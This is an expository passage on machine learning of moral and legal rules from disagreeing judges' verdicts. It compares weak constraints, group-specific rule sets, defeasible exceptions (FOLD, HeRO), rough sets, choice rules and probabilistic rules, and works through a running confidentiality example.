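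The 60 people in the car experiment each gave 45 comparisons of cars that differed in body type, transmission, engine capacity and fuel. In one run, ILASP3 learned four weak constraints for the first person. In order of importance, this person prefers hybrids, likes automatic sedans, wants a small engine, and prefers sedans to SUVs. The sushi experiment used the rankings of 60 people in the same way. In both, Law and colleagues tested the learned preferences on the tenth of each person's comparisons that they had left out of training, and compared the accuracy with published results for three other methods:

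| Method | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 0.880 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 0.747 | 0.81 |
| Aleph (an older ILP system) | 0.729 | 0.78 |

This test is easier than it looks, because someone who prefers car 1 to car 2 and car 2 to car 3 will usually prefer car 1 to car 3. Law and colleagues therefore ran a harder version on the car data. They left every comparison involving one car out of the training data, then tested the rules on those comparisons. Accuracy was still 0.863, even though some people had given circular answers.

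These results show that ILASP can learn a readable and fairly accurate account of one person's preferences from about 40 comparisons. Law and colleagues did not fit a single set of weak constraints to all 60 people, so we can't tell whether pooling would have done worse. Preferences about cars may also be simpler than moral views.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, also modelled each person separately, using 210 pairs of recipes for each of 54 people. Each person sorted 21 recipes in three overlapping lists of ten. Inconsistencies between the lists showed which pairs a person was uncertain about, which can't be checked when people give only one verdict per case. The researchers then trained a neural network for each person and used ILASP to approximate the network, so the learned weak constraints describe the person only indirectly.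 ILASP handled large numbers of features poorly, so they replaced the original 277 ingredients with 12 broad categories. Moral cases with many relevant features would create the same difficulty.

### The same concerns in a different order

Weak constraints can also describe the disagreement between the two groups. In case B, the speaker can tell or stay silent. Telling breaches a confidence, and silence allows harm. Suppose an act counts as wrong if the alternative is better. Group 1's view then takes two weak constraints:

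```
:~ breach.[1@2]
:~ harm.[1@1]
```

Group 2 has the same two constraints as group 1, with the priority levels swapped. Of the three cases, the groups disagree only in case B, where group 1 prefers silence and group 2 prefers telling. In case A, telling is a breach and silence does no harm, so both groups prefer silence. In case C, neither option violates a constraint, so telling is not wrong for either group.

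To learn group 1's ordering, ILASP needs a description of each option and an ordering example, in which `<` means that the first option is preferred:

```
#pos(tell,   {}, {}, {breach.}).
#pos(silent, {}, {}, {harm.}).
#brave_ordering(b1@5, silent, tell, <).
```

Group 2's example would have a penalty of 7 and put `tell` first. A shared task is also possible, and could return group 2's two constraints plus `:~ breach, group1.[1@3]`, which puts confidentiality above everything else for group 1 only.

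However, a concern at a higher priority level always overrides one at a lower level, so with these constraints group 1 would keep a secret no matter how many people disclosing it might save. If the group's members hold a less absolute view, the designer can put both concerns at the same level with different weights, so that enough harm outweighs a breach of secrecy.

Value-based argumentation is also based on the idea that people share concerns but rank them differently. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of two people debating income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this and thinks enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still not give way, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

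Bench-Capon's framework contains a set of arguments, the attacks between them, and the value each argument promotes. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) uses the word "audience" for the ranking itself. In case B, "telling breaks a confidence" and "silence leaves someone in danger" attack each other, and each group's ranking determines which survives.

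Some arguments hold however an audience ranks the values involved. Bench-Capon discusses Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. The debate has six arguments, each based on either life or property. Three are "objectively acceptable", meaning they hold whichever value ranks first: Hal must compensate Carla, even starvation is no defence to theft, and nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. The argument that Hal is endangering Carla's life holds only for an audience that ranks life above property.

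If Carla is not diabetic, Hal's act no longer endangers her, and the dispute depends only on how an audience ranks life and property. An audience that puts life first now accepts that Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay for it, while one that puts property first does not. The change in the facts has turned an agreed conclusion into a disputed one, though neither audience's values have changed. The difference between cases A and B has the same effect on the two groups of judges.

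### Finding the groups

Sometimes the designer knows the groups in advance, for example because the judges come from different regions or professions, or have said which principle they hold. Otherwise, the program has to infer the groups from the verdicts.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. Their method assumes that everyone agrees on what makes a route quick, cheap or comfortable, but that groups give these values different weights. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats both steps. It also makes random changes to avoid settling on a poor solution.

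On average, the weights matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices with one group and 84.5% with three. About 262 people cared mainly about comfort, 88 mainly about time and 38 mainly about cost. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a society's values in the same way, and argues that such groups are to be expected because culture influences what people consider important.

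If the same procedure started with the consent rule and the two-condition rule in the running example, it would assign each judge to the rule that contradicts fewer of their verdicts. This would reproduce groups 1 and 2 exactly. The lone dissenter would join group 1, because the consent rule contradicts one of their verdicts and the two-condition rule contradicts two.

However, only case B separates the two rules, so each judge's assignment depends on very little evidence. If a member of group 2 had pressed "wrong" on case B by accident, the procedure would have put that judge in group 1, and the judge's answers would have appeared to agree perfectly with the consent rule.

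### Accidental groups, small samples and stereotypes

More groups nearly always fit the data better, whether or not the groups are real. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried limits of up to twelve groups, and their method always used as many as the limit allowed. Two groups scored best on a measure that balanced a good fit against clear differences between groups, but the researchers chose three because two hardly improved the fit.

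Penalizing rule length provides some protection against adding unnecessary groups. In the running example, the best single rule scores 9, and two groups score 6 in total. Moving the dissenter into a third group leaves the total at 6, so it does not improve the score. With a penalty of 100 for each judgment the rules fail to match, the totals for one, two and three groups are 603, 105 and 7, so the dissenter gets a separate rule.

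The total of 6 for two groups is too low if the program found the groups itself, because it chose each judge's group to fit the verdicts. Suppose each of these twelve choices adds 1 point, as a literal does. The total for two groups then rises to 18, so the single rule is better, with a total of 9. More disputed cases would justify the split, because each judge is assigned to a group only once, while the single rule's total rises with every disputed case. If the judges had considered three cases like B, and each judge had given the same verdict on all three, two groups would total 18 and the single rule 19. Groups known in advance don't add these 12 points.

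Learning separate rule sets also leaves less data for each one. The car experiment had 45 comparisons per person, and Ren and colleagues' annotators each labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average. A panel of ethicists is unlikely to provide nearly that many judgments. Sharing rules across groups helps because all the judges contribute to them, just as all the annotators helped to train the same underlying language model. But the rule that applies only to group 1 is still based on five verdicts about a single case.

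Group labels can also stereotype people. The program's output for the dissenter in group 1 would be that case A is wrong "by your group's standards", although this judge said the opposite. A person also may not belong to the same group on every question. Ren and colleagues found two annotators with similar tendencies when labelling care and opposite ones when labelling fairness. They also cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) indicating that information about annotators often improves predictions because the model learns individual habits, not patterns shared by a demographic group. A designer can reduce the risk by replacing labels such as nationality with a principle the judge has endorsed, such as `confidentiality_first`, and by asking about it separately for each kind of case.

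Groups found in the data may reflect the situations people were in rather than lasting differences between them. In the train travel data, business travellers made up 23% of the time-focused group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, although the method had no information about why people were travelling. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for a cheap ticket when going shopping. The purpose of the trip then belongs in the description of the choice, because a label attached to the person would give wrong predictions when that purpose changes.

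### Which rule set to act on

Separate rule sets describe what different judges think, but a program that has to act needs one decision. Combining the rule sets afterwards does not always work well. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to produce one label per tweet, their most accurate model of individual annotators did substantially worse than a model trained directly on combined labels. They attribute this partly to having the model predict each annotator's view of tweets unlike any that annotator had labelled.

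Some situations suggest whose rules to use. A program that advises one person could follow that person's principles, and one that works for a hospital could follow the medical profession's rules. This works less well when the decision affects someone else. In case B, the person who shared the secret may want group 1's rule, and the person in danger would presumably want group 2's.

Consistency is also a poor test of whether a rule deserves to be followed. The malicious users in Wang and colleagues' demonstration could have formed a perfectly consistent group, and a learner that gives every group its own rules would have learned a rule set from their verdicts. Deciding which groups to learn from requires a moral judgment that the learner cannot derive from the verdicts.

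The program can act without choosing a group when the rule sets agree, much as Bench-Capon's objectively acceptable arguments are acceptable to every audience. It can treat the disclosure in case A as wrong and the one in case C as permissible. In case B it still has to choose a group, and if it follows the larger one, it reaches the same verdict as the pooled rule.

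## Treating disagreement as a sign that the rule has exceptions

If the two groups share the same concerns and differ only over which concern gives way in case B, a designer does not need to learn a separate ranking for each group. The seven "not wrong" verdicts may be evidence that the rule about confidences has an exception, rather than mistakes or signs of a separate morality.

### Moral rules that hold by default

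The best-known philosophical account of rules with exceptions comes from W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then finding that breaking the promise would prevent a serious accident. Ross thinks breaking it is justified, but he doesn't think promises matter only for the good they do. If keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, he would keep the promise. He explains this with two "prima facie duties", one to keep promises and one to relieve distress. A prima facie duty is what a person ought to do if nothing else of moral significance counts against it. Even when preventing the accident takes priority, the promise is still a reason to meet the friend.

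Someone who accepts a confidence has made something like a promise, so case B has the same structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross generally gave promises more weight than the general good, so only a substantial benefit justifies breaking one. For a rule learner, keeping the promise is the default and a large enough benefit is the exception.

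Legal theorists call such rules defeasible, a word that H. L. A. Hart brought into the field in 1951. Hart pointed out that a student who has learned the conditions for a valid contract must still learn what can follow the word "unless". According to the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, when a general rule gives an unacceptable answer, we can either treat the rule as refuted and replace it, or keep it as a default and limit it on separate grounds. European privacy law does the second. It generally lets organisations process personal data only with the person's consent, but it has many exceptions that protect other people's rights or important social values. Group 2's view of case B has the same form.

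People also seem to reason this way without being taught to. Sartor reports experiments by Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff (2016) in which participants learned that anyone who kills a person should be punished for manslaughter, and that Bert had killed someone. Most concluded that Bert should be punished, but they withdrew the conclusion when they learned that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions, even though the original rule did not mention disorders.

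The legal logician Carlos Alchourrón opposed this picture and wanted scholars to write every exception into the rule itself, so that "if p then q", with exception r, becomes "if p and not r then q". The two-condition rule has this form. Sartor replies that such rules would become very complex and would no longer record why one consideration outweighed another. Keeping exceptions separate also lets a learner add one without rewriting the rule it already has.

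Ross's theory does not fully support rule learning, though. Ross denied that any principle settles which prima facie duty is weightier in a particular case, and compared the decision to judging how beautiful a poem is as a whole. A learned rule that excuses every disclosure that averts serious danger is such a principle, and it would excuse the disclosure whether the secret was embarrassing or could ruin a life. A designer can add features for how grave the secret was and how likely the danger was, but if Ross is right, no list of features will settle every case.

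### Learning the default first

In 1995 Dimopoulos and Kakas proposed a simple way to learn rules with exceptions. Their program learns a general rule, then applies the same learning method to the cases that contradict it. The resulting rule for the exceptions may have counterexamples of its own, so the program repeats the process.

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, apply this idea to programs with negation as failure. Their algorithm, FOLD, works as follows when the task is to learn what is wrong:

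1. Start with the rule that everything is wrong. Add conditions one at a time, without using "not", choosing whichever best separates the "wrong" cases from the rest.
2. When no further condition helps, collect the "not wrong" cases to which the rule still applies.
3. Swap the labels and run the same procedure on these cases. Attach the result to the original rule as an exception, under an invented name such as `ab0` (short for "abnormal").
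4. If some cases have no pattern, list them by name.

To choose a condition, FOLD calculates its information gain,

t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))],

where p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples to which the rule applies before the change, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples that remain.

Suppose FOLD receives group 2's verdicts on the three cases, plus a case D in which someone keeps a secret and nobody objects. At first the rule applies to one "wrong" case and three others. Adding the condition `disclosure(X)` removes case D, for a gain of log₂(1/3) − log₂(1/4), or about 0.42. Neither consent nor averted danger is present in case A, so neither can improve the rule. FOLD therefore swaps the labels, looks for what cases B and C have that case A lacks, and returns:

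```
wrong(X) :- disclosure(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X)   :- averts_danger(X).
ab0(X)   :- consent(X).
```

This gives the same verdicts as the two-condition rule, but it is organised as a default with two exceptions. FOLD needs case D to learn that disclosure is normally wrong, because D is the only case that isn't a disclosure. Without it, no first condition has any gain, and FOLD merely lists case A by name.

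Exceptions can have exceptions too. From one set of examples, FOLD learned that birds fly, that penguins do not, and that "super penguins" do.

Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R, a version of FOLD that also handles numbers, with the older ILP system Aleph on ten standard datasets. FOLD-R was more accurate on six, equal on three and slightly worse on one. The largest difference was on 125 Japanese credit applications, where FOLD-R reached 81% accuracy and Aleph 53%. FOLD-R learned four rules with exceptions on that dataset. On two datasets where it learned no exceptions, the systems' accuracies were within a point of each other. The exceptions therefore seem to account for much of the improvement, although none of these datasets concerned moral judgments.

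### Ranking rules by strength

Exceptions can also take the form of stronger rules. *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) illustrates this with a small theory of criminal law. The weakest rule is that a defendant is presumed innocent, a stronger one is that evidence implies guilt, and a still stronger one is that an alibi implies innocence. When several rules apply, the strongest determines the conclusion. The theory also contains a "defeater", a rule that can block a conclusion without establishing the opposite. Here, the lack of a motive can block a finding of guilt but cannot prove innocence.

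Johnston and Governatori's program, HeRO, learns such a ranking from past cases. It starts with no rules, then repeatedly considers every possible rule at every position in the ranking. The gain of a rule is the number of cases it corrects minus the number it makes wrong. HeRO adds the rule with the highest gain, and stops when no rule has a positive gain. To save time, it skips rules that cannot have the highest gain. Adding conditions to a rule makes it apply to fewer cases, so if a rule corrects ten cases, a more specific version of it can correct at most ten.

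| Dataset | HeRO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 125 credit applications | 90% with 8 rules, 97% with 16 | DefGen, which builds rules from statistical associations: 87% with 46 rules, 84% with 55 |
| 2,400 invented claims for a welfare benefit | 99.8% | Neural networks: 98.75% to 99.25% |
| A harder set of welfare claims | 82% | Neural network: 77% |

HeRO's 97% and FOLD-R's 81% are not comparable, although both appear to come from the same 125 credit applications. Johnston and Governatori define accuracy as the share of a dataset's records that a theory classifies correctly, and they mention no separate test set. FOLD-R was scored on cases held out of training. HeRO might therefore do much worse than 97% on new applications.

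The welfare experiment shows how a learner can miss a condition and still score well. The fictional benefit goes to pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, and one of its six conditions is that they paid contributions in at least four of the last five years. HeRO's rules leave out contributions but misclassified only four claims, because hardly anyone in the data failed only that condition. The harder dataset tested each condition in isolation, and accuracy fell to 82%. Learning moral exceptions also requires cases that isolate the relevant condition. Case B can show whether averting danger matters because it differs from case A only in that respect.

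Readable rules help people catch mistakes. One of HeRO's published rules refuses the benefit when the spouse is an in-patient at a nearby hospital, although the stated condition for receiving it requires the hospital to be nearby. This may be a misprint or a coding error, but anyone who compares the rule with the condition can see the contradiction.

The welfare data also supported two opposite defaults. In one version of HeRO's theory, claimants receive the benefit unless an exception applies. In another, equally accurate version, they don't receive it unless they meet certain conditions. A claimant about whom nothing is known would receive the benefit only under the first version. This choice matters because whoever relies on an exception has to prove it, a point Sartor quotes from Leibniz.

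The running example has the same ambiguity. If the designer labels each case by majority vote, HeRO starts with "not wrong", which is right in two of the three cases, and then adds a stronger rule for disclosures with no consent and no danger averted. FOLD started with "wrong". The two theories classify all three cases the same way, but if nobody recorded whether the person consented or whether there was any danger, FOLD's theory classifies the disclosure as wrong and HeRO's as not wrong. The designer cannot tell from the verdicts which default is better, and so has to decide who should bear the burden of proof.

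### Exceptions in past court cases

Courts often discover exceptions one case at a time, so their decisions are well suited to these learners. According to *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling legal decisions, early researchers used Prolog, but ASP suits the law better because Prolog has limited ways to handle exceptions.

Athakravi, Law and colleagues (2015), in *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP*, start from a default judgment and look for the smallest sets of facts that overturned it. In their example, the question is whether a seller has deprived a buyer of what the contract promised. The default answer is no. In one past case the goods arrived on time but damaged, and the answer was yes. In another, the goods also arrived on time and damaged, but the seller could repair them, the buyer set a time limit for the repair, and the seller met it.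 The answer there was no. The program turns these cases into three rules, which in words are:

- The buyer is not deprived, unless exception 0 applies.
- Exception 0 applies if the goods arrived on time and damaged, unless exception 1 applies.
- Exception 1 applies if the damage was repairable, the buyer set a time limit, and the seller met it.

If the seller missed the time limit in a new case, exception 1 does not apply, so the program predicts that the buyer has been deprived.

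However, the method can copy incidental facts into an exception. Exception 0 requires the goods to have arrived on time only because they did in the past case. If damaged goods arrived late, no exception would apply, and the program would conclude that the buyer got what the contract promised. A lawyer reading the rules could see why the program makes this absurd prediction, but it would remain until a further precedent corrected it.

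Both this method and HeRO assume that identical cases have identical outcomes. Athakravi and colleagues leave inconsistent cases to future work. Johnston and Governatori say that inconsistency may come from noise, borderline cases or changes in legal practice, and suggest cleaning the data before learning, for instance by marking inconsistent cases as having no known conclusion. For a panel of moral judges, this assumption removes the conflicts that the designer wants to understand.

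### What a missing feature can explain

Some conflicts disappear when the designer describes the cases better. If the records do not mention danger, for instance, cases A and B merge into the single 16-to-8 split described earlier:

| Description | Verdicts on disclosure without consent | Best rule | Uncovered verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger not recorded | 16 wrong, 8 not wrong | Consent rule | 8 | 10 |
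| Danger recorded | A: 11 wrong, 1 not wrong; B: 5 wrong, 7 not wrong | Two-condition rule | 6 | 9 |

Recording danger reduces the number of uncovered verdicts only from eight to six. The seven "not wrong" verdicts on case B, which had looked like mistakes, now follow from a rule with an exception, but the five "wrong" verdicts on case B have become uncovered.

No rule based on these features can do better. An exception needs some difference between the cases it covers and the cases it doesn't, and the twelve verdicts on case B all share one description. If FOLD received each verdict as a separate example, it could only list some of the case B verdicts by name, which would not help with a new case.

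A richer description might separate them. Suppose the designer asks the judges what they had in mind, and only group 2 had assumed that the disclosure was the only way to avert the danger. The designer adds the fact `only_way` to the context of group 2's verdicts on case B, and ILASP can now learn this rule:

```
wrong :- not consent, not only_way.
```

It has three literals and leaves only the lone dissent on case A uncovered, so it scores 4, compared with 7 for the best hypothesis with group labels. Both groups accept that disclosure without consent is wrong unless nothing else would avert the danger, but they had been judging different situations. If all twelve judges had pictured the same situation, asking the question would have added no information, and the split of five to seven would remain.

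Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, partly automate the search for such features. They collected judgments from 101 people on 300 short scenarios, 50 variations on each of six acts, such as stealing or lying out of self-interest. Participants could blame the act, support it or remain neutral. Their program, COMETH, groups scenarios about the same act when people's answers are similarly distributed, and starts a new group when a scenario's answers differ too much from those in every existing group. A language model then looks for features that the scenarios in one group share and the others lack. For a farmer who shoots a stranger approaching the barn, the features included an armed attacker and the late hour.

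COMETH's predictions matched the majority's answer in about 60% of scenarios. Language models that answered directly matched it in about 30%, which is no better than guessing among three answers. All three were open models, the largest with 80 billion parameters, so stronger models might have done better. The result still suggests that much of the variation between scenarios follows from their circumstances. But people also disagreed about the same scenario. In the farmer's case, 59% supported the shooting, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed the farmer. COMETH uses this spread of answers to group the scenarios but does not explain it.

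Careless descriptions can also make cases look different when they aren't. *XAI-LAW* notes that legal rules often use different terms with the same meaning. If one person records "danger averted" and another records "harm prevented", a learner will treat them as separate features and may learn an exception for only one of them.

A different kind of logic can cover opposite verdicts on identical descriptions, but its rules then leave open which verdict applies to a new case with that description. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) presents a method for learning rules that depend on assumptions, where an exception is an argument against an assumption. In the paper's example, *a* and *b* are each both a Quaker and a Republican, but only *a* is a pacifist. The learned rules allow two arguments about anyone who is both. The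 first rests on the assumption that the person is a normal Quaker, and concludes that they are a pacifist. The second rests on the assumption that they are a normal Republican, and concludes that they are not a normal Quaker. Each argument defeats the other, so either can stand. The method is "brave", meaning that it needs only one consistent way of settling all such conflicts that matches the examples. It can therefore accept the first argument for *a* and the second for *b*.

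De Angelis and colleagues report that their system performs well compared with ILASP on standard benchmarks. It could also cover conflicting verdicts on case B if the designer entered each verdict as a separate act. But for a new Quaker who is also a Republican, the rules permit either conclusion. They represent the conflict between the two considerations but don't predict which will prevail.

### Can exceptions excuse any mistake?

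One objection is that a learner allowed enough exceptions never has to treat a verdict as an error. *An algorithm for the induction of defeasible logic theories from databases* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) proves a version of this by showing that every consistent dataset has a defeasible theory that fits it perfectly. The proof gives every past case its own rule and ranks more specific rules above more general ones. The resulting theory memorises the cases, including any mistaken verdicts.

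Johnston and Governatori reply that the learner should seek the smallest theory that fits. With fewer rules, each rule has to account for more cases and is more likely to apply to new ones. They also prove that finding the smallest theory is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. HeRO therefore adds one rule at a time and produces a theory that is small but perhaps not the smallest.

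HeRO's own results suggest that this protection is weak. On the credit applications, going from 8 rules to 16 raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. That is about nine more correct applications out of 125, or little more than one per extra rule on average. Some of the extra rules may describe real exceptions, but memorising errors would also produce rules that fit a single case.

ILASP's score is stricter because every literal in an exception adds to it. Suppose the records include the time of each answer, and only the dissenter on case A answered at night. Adding `not night` to the two-condition rule would cover the dissent. With penalties of 1, the extra literal adds 1 to the score and removes a penalty of 1, so the score stays at 9 and doesn't favor the longer rule. With penalties of 100, the learner would adopt the longer rule, which classes disclosures as wrong only when they are judged by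 day.

FOLD still fits cases that follow no pattern, but it lists them by name instead of inventing a condition. In one example, the only fact given about a jet is that it flies, so FOLD adds a rule for that jet alone. A designer can then check whether each listed case is a mistake or needs a better description.

The exception view also allows for mistaken moral judgments. Ross accepted that some moral convictions are mistaken, but thought people should give them up only when they conflict with others that hold up better under reflection. A learner cannot apply this test by counting literals, because the test requires thinking about the reasons for a judgment.

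Even a short exception that predicts new verdicts well may not be a good moral rule. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that psychologists have found to affect people's judgments, such as how someone describes the outcome, how emotional the situation is, and how close the people involved are. A learner could find that judges excuse a disclosure more often when the story is moving, and add an exception for moving stories. The judges themselves might reject that exception if they saw it.

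## Keeping the conflict in the output: no verdict, several verdicts or graded verdicts

All twelve judges read the same description of case B, but they split five to seven. Any single verdict on that case therefore misstates what some of them think. "Not wrong", for example, is false for five judges. A program that reports the split is accurate for all twelve. It also shows its user that the judges disagreed about case B and were unanimous about case C, which a program that returns "not wrong" for both cases would hide.

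*Rough set based processing of inconsistent information* defends this view for decision data in general. It argues that contradictions in the input are not noise or error, and that a learner should keep them separate from what is certain.

A program that can report conflict could answer "judges might disagree" to every question. Nobody could contradict it, but it would be useless. A good method has to report the conflict on case B and still give a definite verdict on case C, and preferably on case A too.

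### Withholding a verdict

Johnston and Governatori, whose program HeRO learns ranked rules from past cases, list three ways to repair records in which identical cases have different outcomes. The user can delete the conflicting records, keep only the most recent result, or replace them all with one record marked as having no known conclusion.

Deleting the verdicts on case B means the outcome for that case may be accidental, as happened earlier when a training set with only cases A and C led to the consent rule. Keeping only the most recent verdict makes the outcome depend on which judge answered last. That makes some sense if norms have changed, and Johnston and Governatori also suggest a gentler version, in which older records count for less.

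Only the third repair preserves the conflict. HeRO counts a record with no known conclusion as correct only if the rules prove neither verdict, so a rule set that decides case B loses accuracy.

Defeasible logic can withhold a verdict because its rules can block one another. Take these three rules:

- A disclosure is wrong if there was no consent.
- A disclosure is not wrong if there was consent.
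- A disclosure is not wrong if it averts serious danger.

Suppose none of the rules ranks above another. Only the first rule applies to case A, so the logic concludes that A is wrong. Only the second applies to case C, so it concludes that C is not wrong. On case B the first and third rules contradict each other, so the logic proves neither conclusion, and a user can see which two considerations conflict. Ranking the third rule above the first would give group 2's verdict, and the reverse ranking would give group 1's.

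HeRO puts all its rules in a single order of strength, so it can't leave two rules tied. It may still reach no conclusion on case B if none of its rules apply to it, or if a defeater blocks the rule that does.

Johnston and Governatori consider no answer better than an incorrect one in a program that gives legal advice. But withholding a verdict whenever the records conflict makes the program very sensitive to dissent. One of the twelve judges said "not wrong" about case A, so a designer who follows the procedure strictly would withhold a verdict on that case as well.

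### Certain rules and possible rules

Rough set theory, developed by the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak, separates settled cases from disputed ones before rule learning begins. In *Rough Set Theory with Applications to Data Mining*, Grzymala-Busse explains how this leads to a set of certain rules and a set of possible rules.

The method groups examples that have the same description. The "lower approximation" of "wrong" contains the groups in which every verdict is "wrong", and the "upper approximation" contains those with at least one such verdict. Rules learned from the lower approximation are certain, while those learned from the upper one are only possible. A more flexible version replaces unanimity with a threshold, such as 90% of the verdicts.

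| Case | Verdicts | If certainty requires unanimity | If certainty requires 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 wrong, 1 not wrong | Possibly wrong, possibly not | Certainly wrong |
| B | 5 wrong, 7 not wrong | Possibly wrong, possibly not | Possibly wrong, possibly not |
| C | 12 not wrong | Certainly not wrong | Certainly not wrong |

With unanimity, the only certain rule is that a disclosure with consent is not wrong. "Wrong if there was no consent" is a possible rule. With the 90% threshold, it is also certain that a disclosure is wrong if there was no consent and the disclosure averted no danger. At 50%, the method becomes a majority vote, and case B is "certainly" not wrong. The designer's threshold therefore determines how much disagreement the output shows. "Certain" here describes agreement among the judges, who could all be mistaken.

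### Several verdicts from one program

ILASP can represent permitted disagreement with a choice rule, which allows a statement to be true without requiring it:

```
0{wrong}1 :- not consent.
```

The numbers mean that at least zero and at most one of the statements in braces is true. A disclosure without consent now has two answer sets, one with `wrong` and one without. As with the coins described earlier, each positive example needs only one matching answer set, so this rule covers all twelve verdicts on case B. Some older systems, such as XHAIL, can't do this because they require a single answer set to fit every example.

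However, the rule without its condition, `0{wrong}1.`, covers all 36 verdicts when the designer enters them as positive examples. If the choice counts as one literal, this rule scores 1, compared with 9 for the two-condition rule, so ILASP would return the unconditional rule. The program would then allow either verdict on every case.

Law and colleagues show the same problem with a small Sudoku. A correct program needs a choice rule that puts a number in each cell, plus constraints that forbid repeats in any row, column or block. If the learner is given only correctly completed grids, it drops the constraints, because the choice rule alone is shorter and covers every example. To learn the constraints, it needs examples of invalid grids.

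The remedy for moral verdicts is to enter the settled ones as negative examples, which no answer set may match. The judges were unanimous on case C, so no answer set for that case may contain `wrong`. If the designer also treats the eleven "wrong" verdicts on case A as settled, no answer set for that case may leave `wrong` out:

```
#neg(a_settled@11,   {},      {wrong}, {}).
#pos(a_not_wrong@1,  {},      {wrong}, {}).
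#pos(b_wrong@5,      {wrong}, {},      {averts_danger.}).
#pos(b_not_wrong@7,  {},      {wrong}, {averts_danger.}).
#neg(c_settled@12,   {wrong}, {},      {consent.}).
```

The scores change as follows:

| Hypothesis | Length | Uncovered verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0{wrong}1.` | 1 | 11 on A, 12 on C | 24 |
| Two-condition rule | 3 | 1 on A, 5 on B | 9 |
| Two-condition rule and `0{wrong}1 :- not consent.` | 5 | 1 on A | 6 |

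The last hypothesis has the lowest score. It makes case A wrong, leaves case B open and makes case C not wrong. (A version whose choice rule has the condition `averts_danger` scores the same. As before, the two differ only when the person consented and the disclosure averted a danger.)

This result depends on the designer's decision to treat an eleven-to-one vote as settled. If the designer had entered the verdicts on case A as positive examples, the choice rule with `not consent` would have been the only winner, with a score of 2, and case A would have been as open as case B.

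Choice rules also lose information about the judges. The two answer sets for case B would be the same if the vote had been six to six. A program with two cases like B would have four answer sets, because the choices are independent. In two of them, one disclosure is wrong and the other is not, a combination that neither group's principle allows.

### Graded verdicts from vote shares

De Raedt, Dries and colleagues, in *Inducing Probabilistic Relational Rules from Probabilistic Examples*, present ProbFOIL+, an ILP system that can preserve the size of a split. Each example has a target probability instead of a yes-or-no label, and the system looks for rules that minimise

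loss = Σ |P(xᵢ) − pᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the target for example xᵢ and P(xᵢ) is the probability that the rules give it.

Each rule also has a probability. If the targets are the shares of judges who said "wrong", which are 0.92 on case A, 0.42 on case B and 0 on case C, two rules fit them exactly:

```
0.92 :: wrong(X) :- no_consent(X), averts_nothing(X).
0.42 :: wrong(X) :- no_consent(X), averts_danger(X).
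```

The ordinary two-condition rule gives case A a probability of 1 and case B a probability of 0, for a loss of 0.5.

When ProbFOIL+ evaluates a possible rule, it treats case B as 0.42 of a positive example and 0.58 of a negative one. If the rules predicted 0.60, 0.42 of that would count as correct and the remaining 0.18 as a false positive.

The designer has to calculate the shares before learning starts. Suppose the designer instead entered the twelve verdicts on case B separately, with targets of 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". A prediction p would then have a total loss of 5(1 − p) + 7p, or 5 + 2p, which is lowest when p is 0. The best prediction would be the majority's verdict of "not wrong", and it would not reflect the five "wrong" verdicts.

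Vote shares also fit badly with ProbFOIL+ because it treats the probabilities of different rules as independent when it combines them. Suppose five of twelve judges object to an act, all five on the same two grounds, and each ground has its own rule with a probability of 0.42. Together the rules give a probability of 1 − 0.58², or about 0.66, although the share of judges who object is only 0.42.

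### Why a vote share is not the probability that an act is wrong

De Raedt and colleagues interpret a prediction as a degree of belief that a statement is true. A vote share measures only how divided the judges are, so converting it into a degree of belief requires assumptions about how reliable the judges are.

The same share of "wrong" votes can correspond to very different probabilities that the disclosure in case B is wrong, depending on how many judges vote and how often they err. Suppose the case has a correct verdict, both verdicts are equally likely at the start, and judges err independently. If five of twelve judges (42%) say "wrong" and each errs one time in three, the probability that the disclosure is wrong is 20%. If each errs only one time in ten, the probability is about 1%. If 50 of 120 judges (also 42%) say "wrong" and each errs one time in three, it is roughly one in a million.

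If 42% of the judges consider an act wrong, a program can report that figure as a fact about the panel, but the votes alone don't support the moral claim that there is a 42% chance the act is wrong. The calculation above is also of no use if the two groups disagree over moral principles, not because of a mistake.

### Levels of certainty

Judges may be able to say that one verdict is firmer than another, but not by how much. In *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to learn rules with levels of certainty. The levels only need an order, so they can be words such as "slightly", "highly" and "absolutely". A line of reasoning is as certain as its least certain rule or fact. If several lines of reasoning support the same conclusion, the most certain one determines the conclusion's level. Unlike in ProbFOIL+, two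 objections at the same level therefore don't add up to a firmer one.

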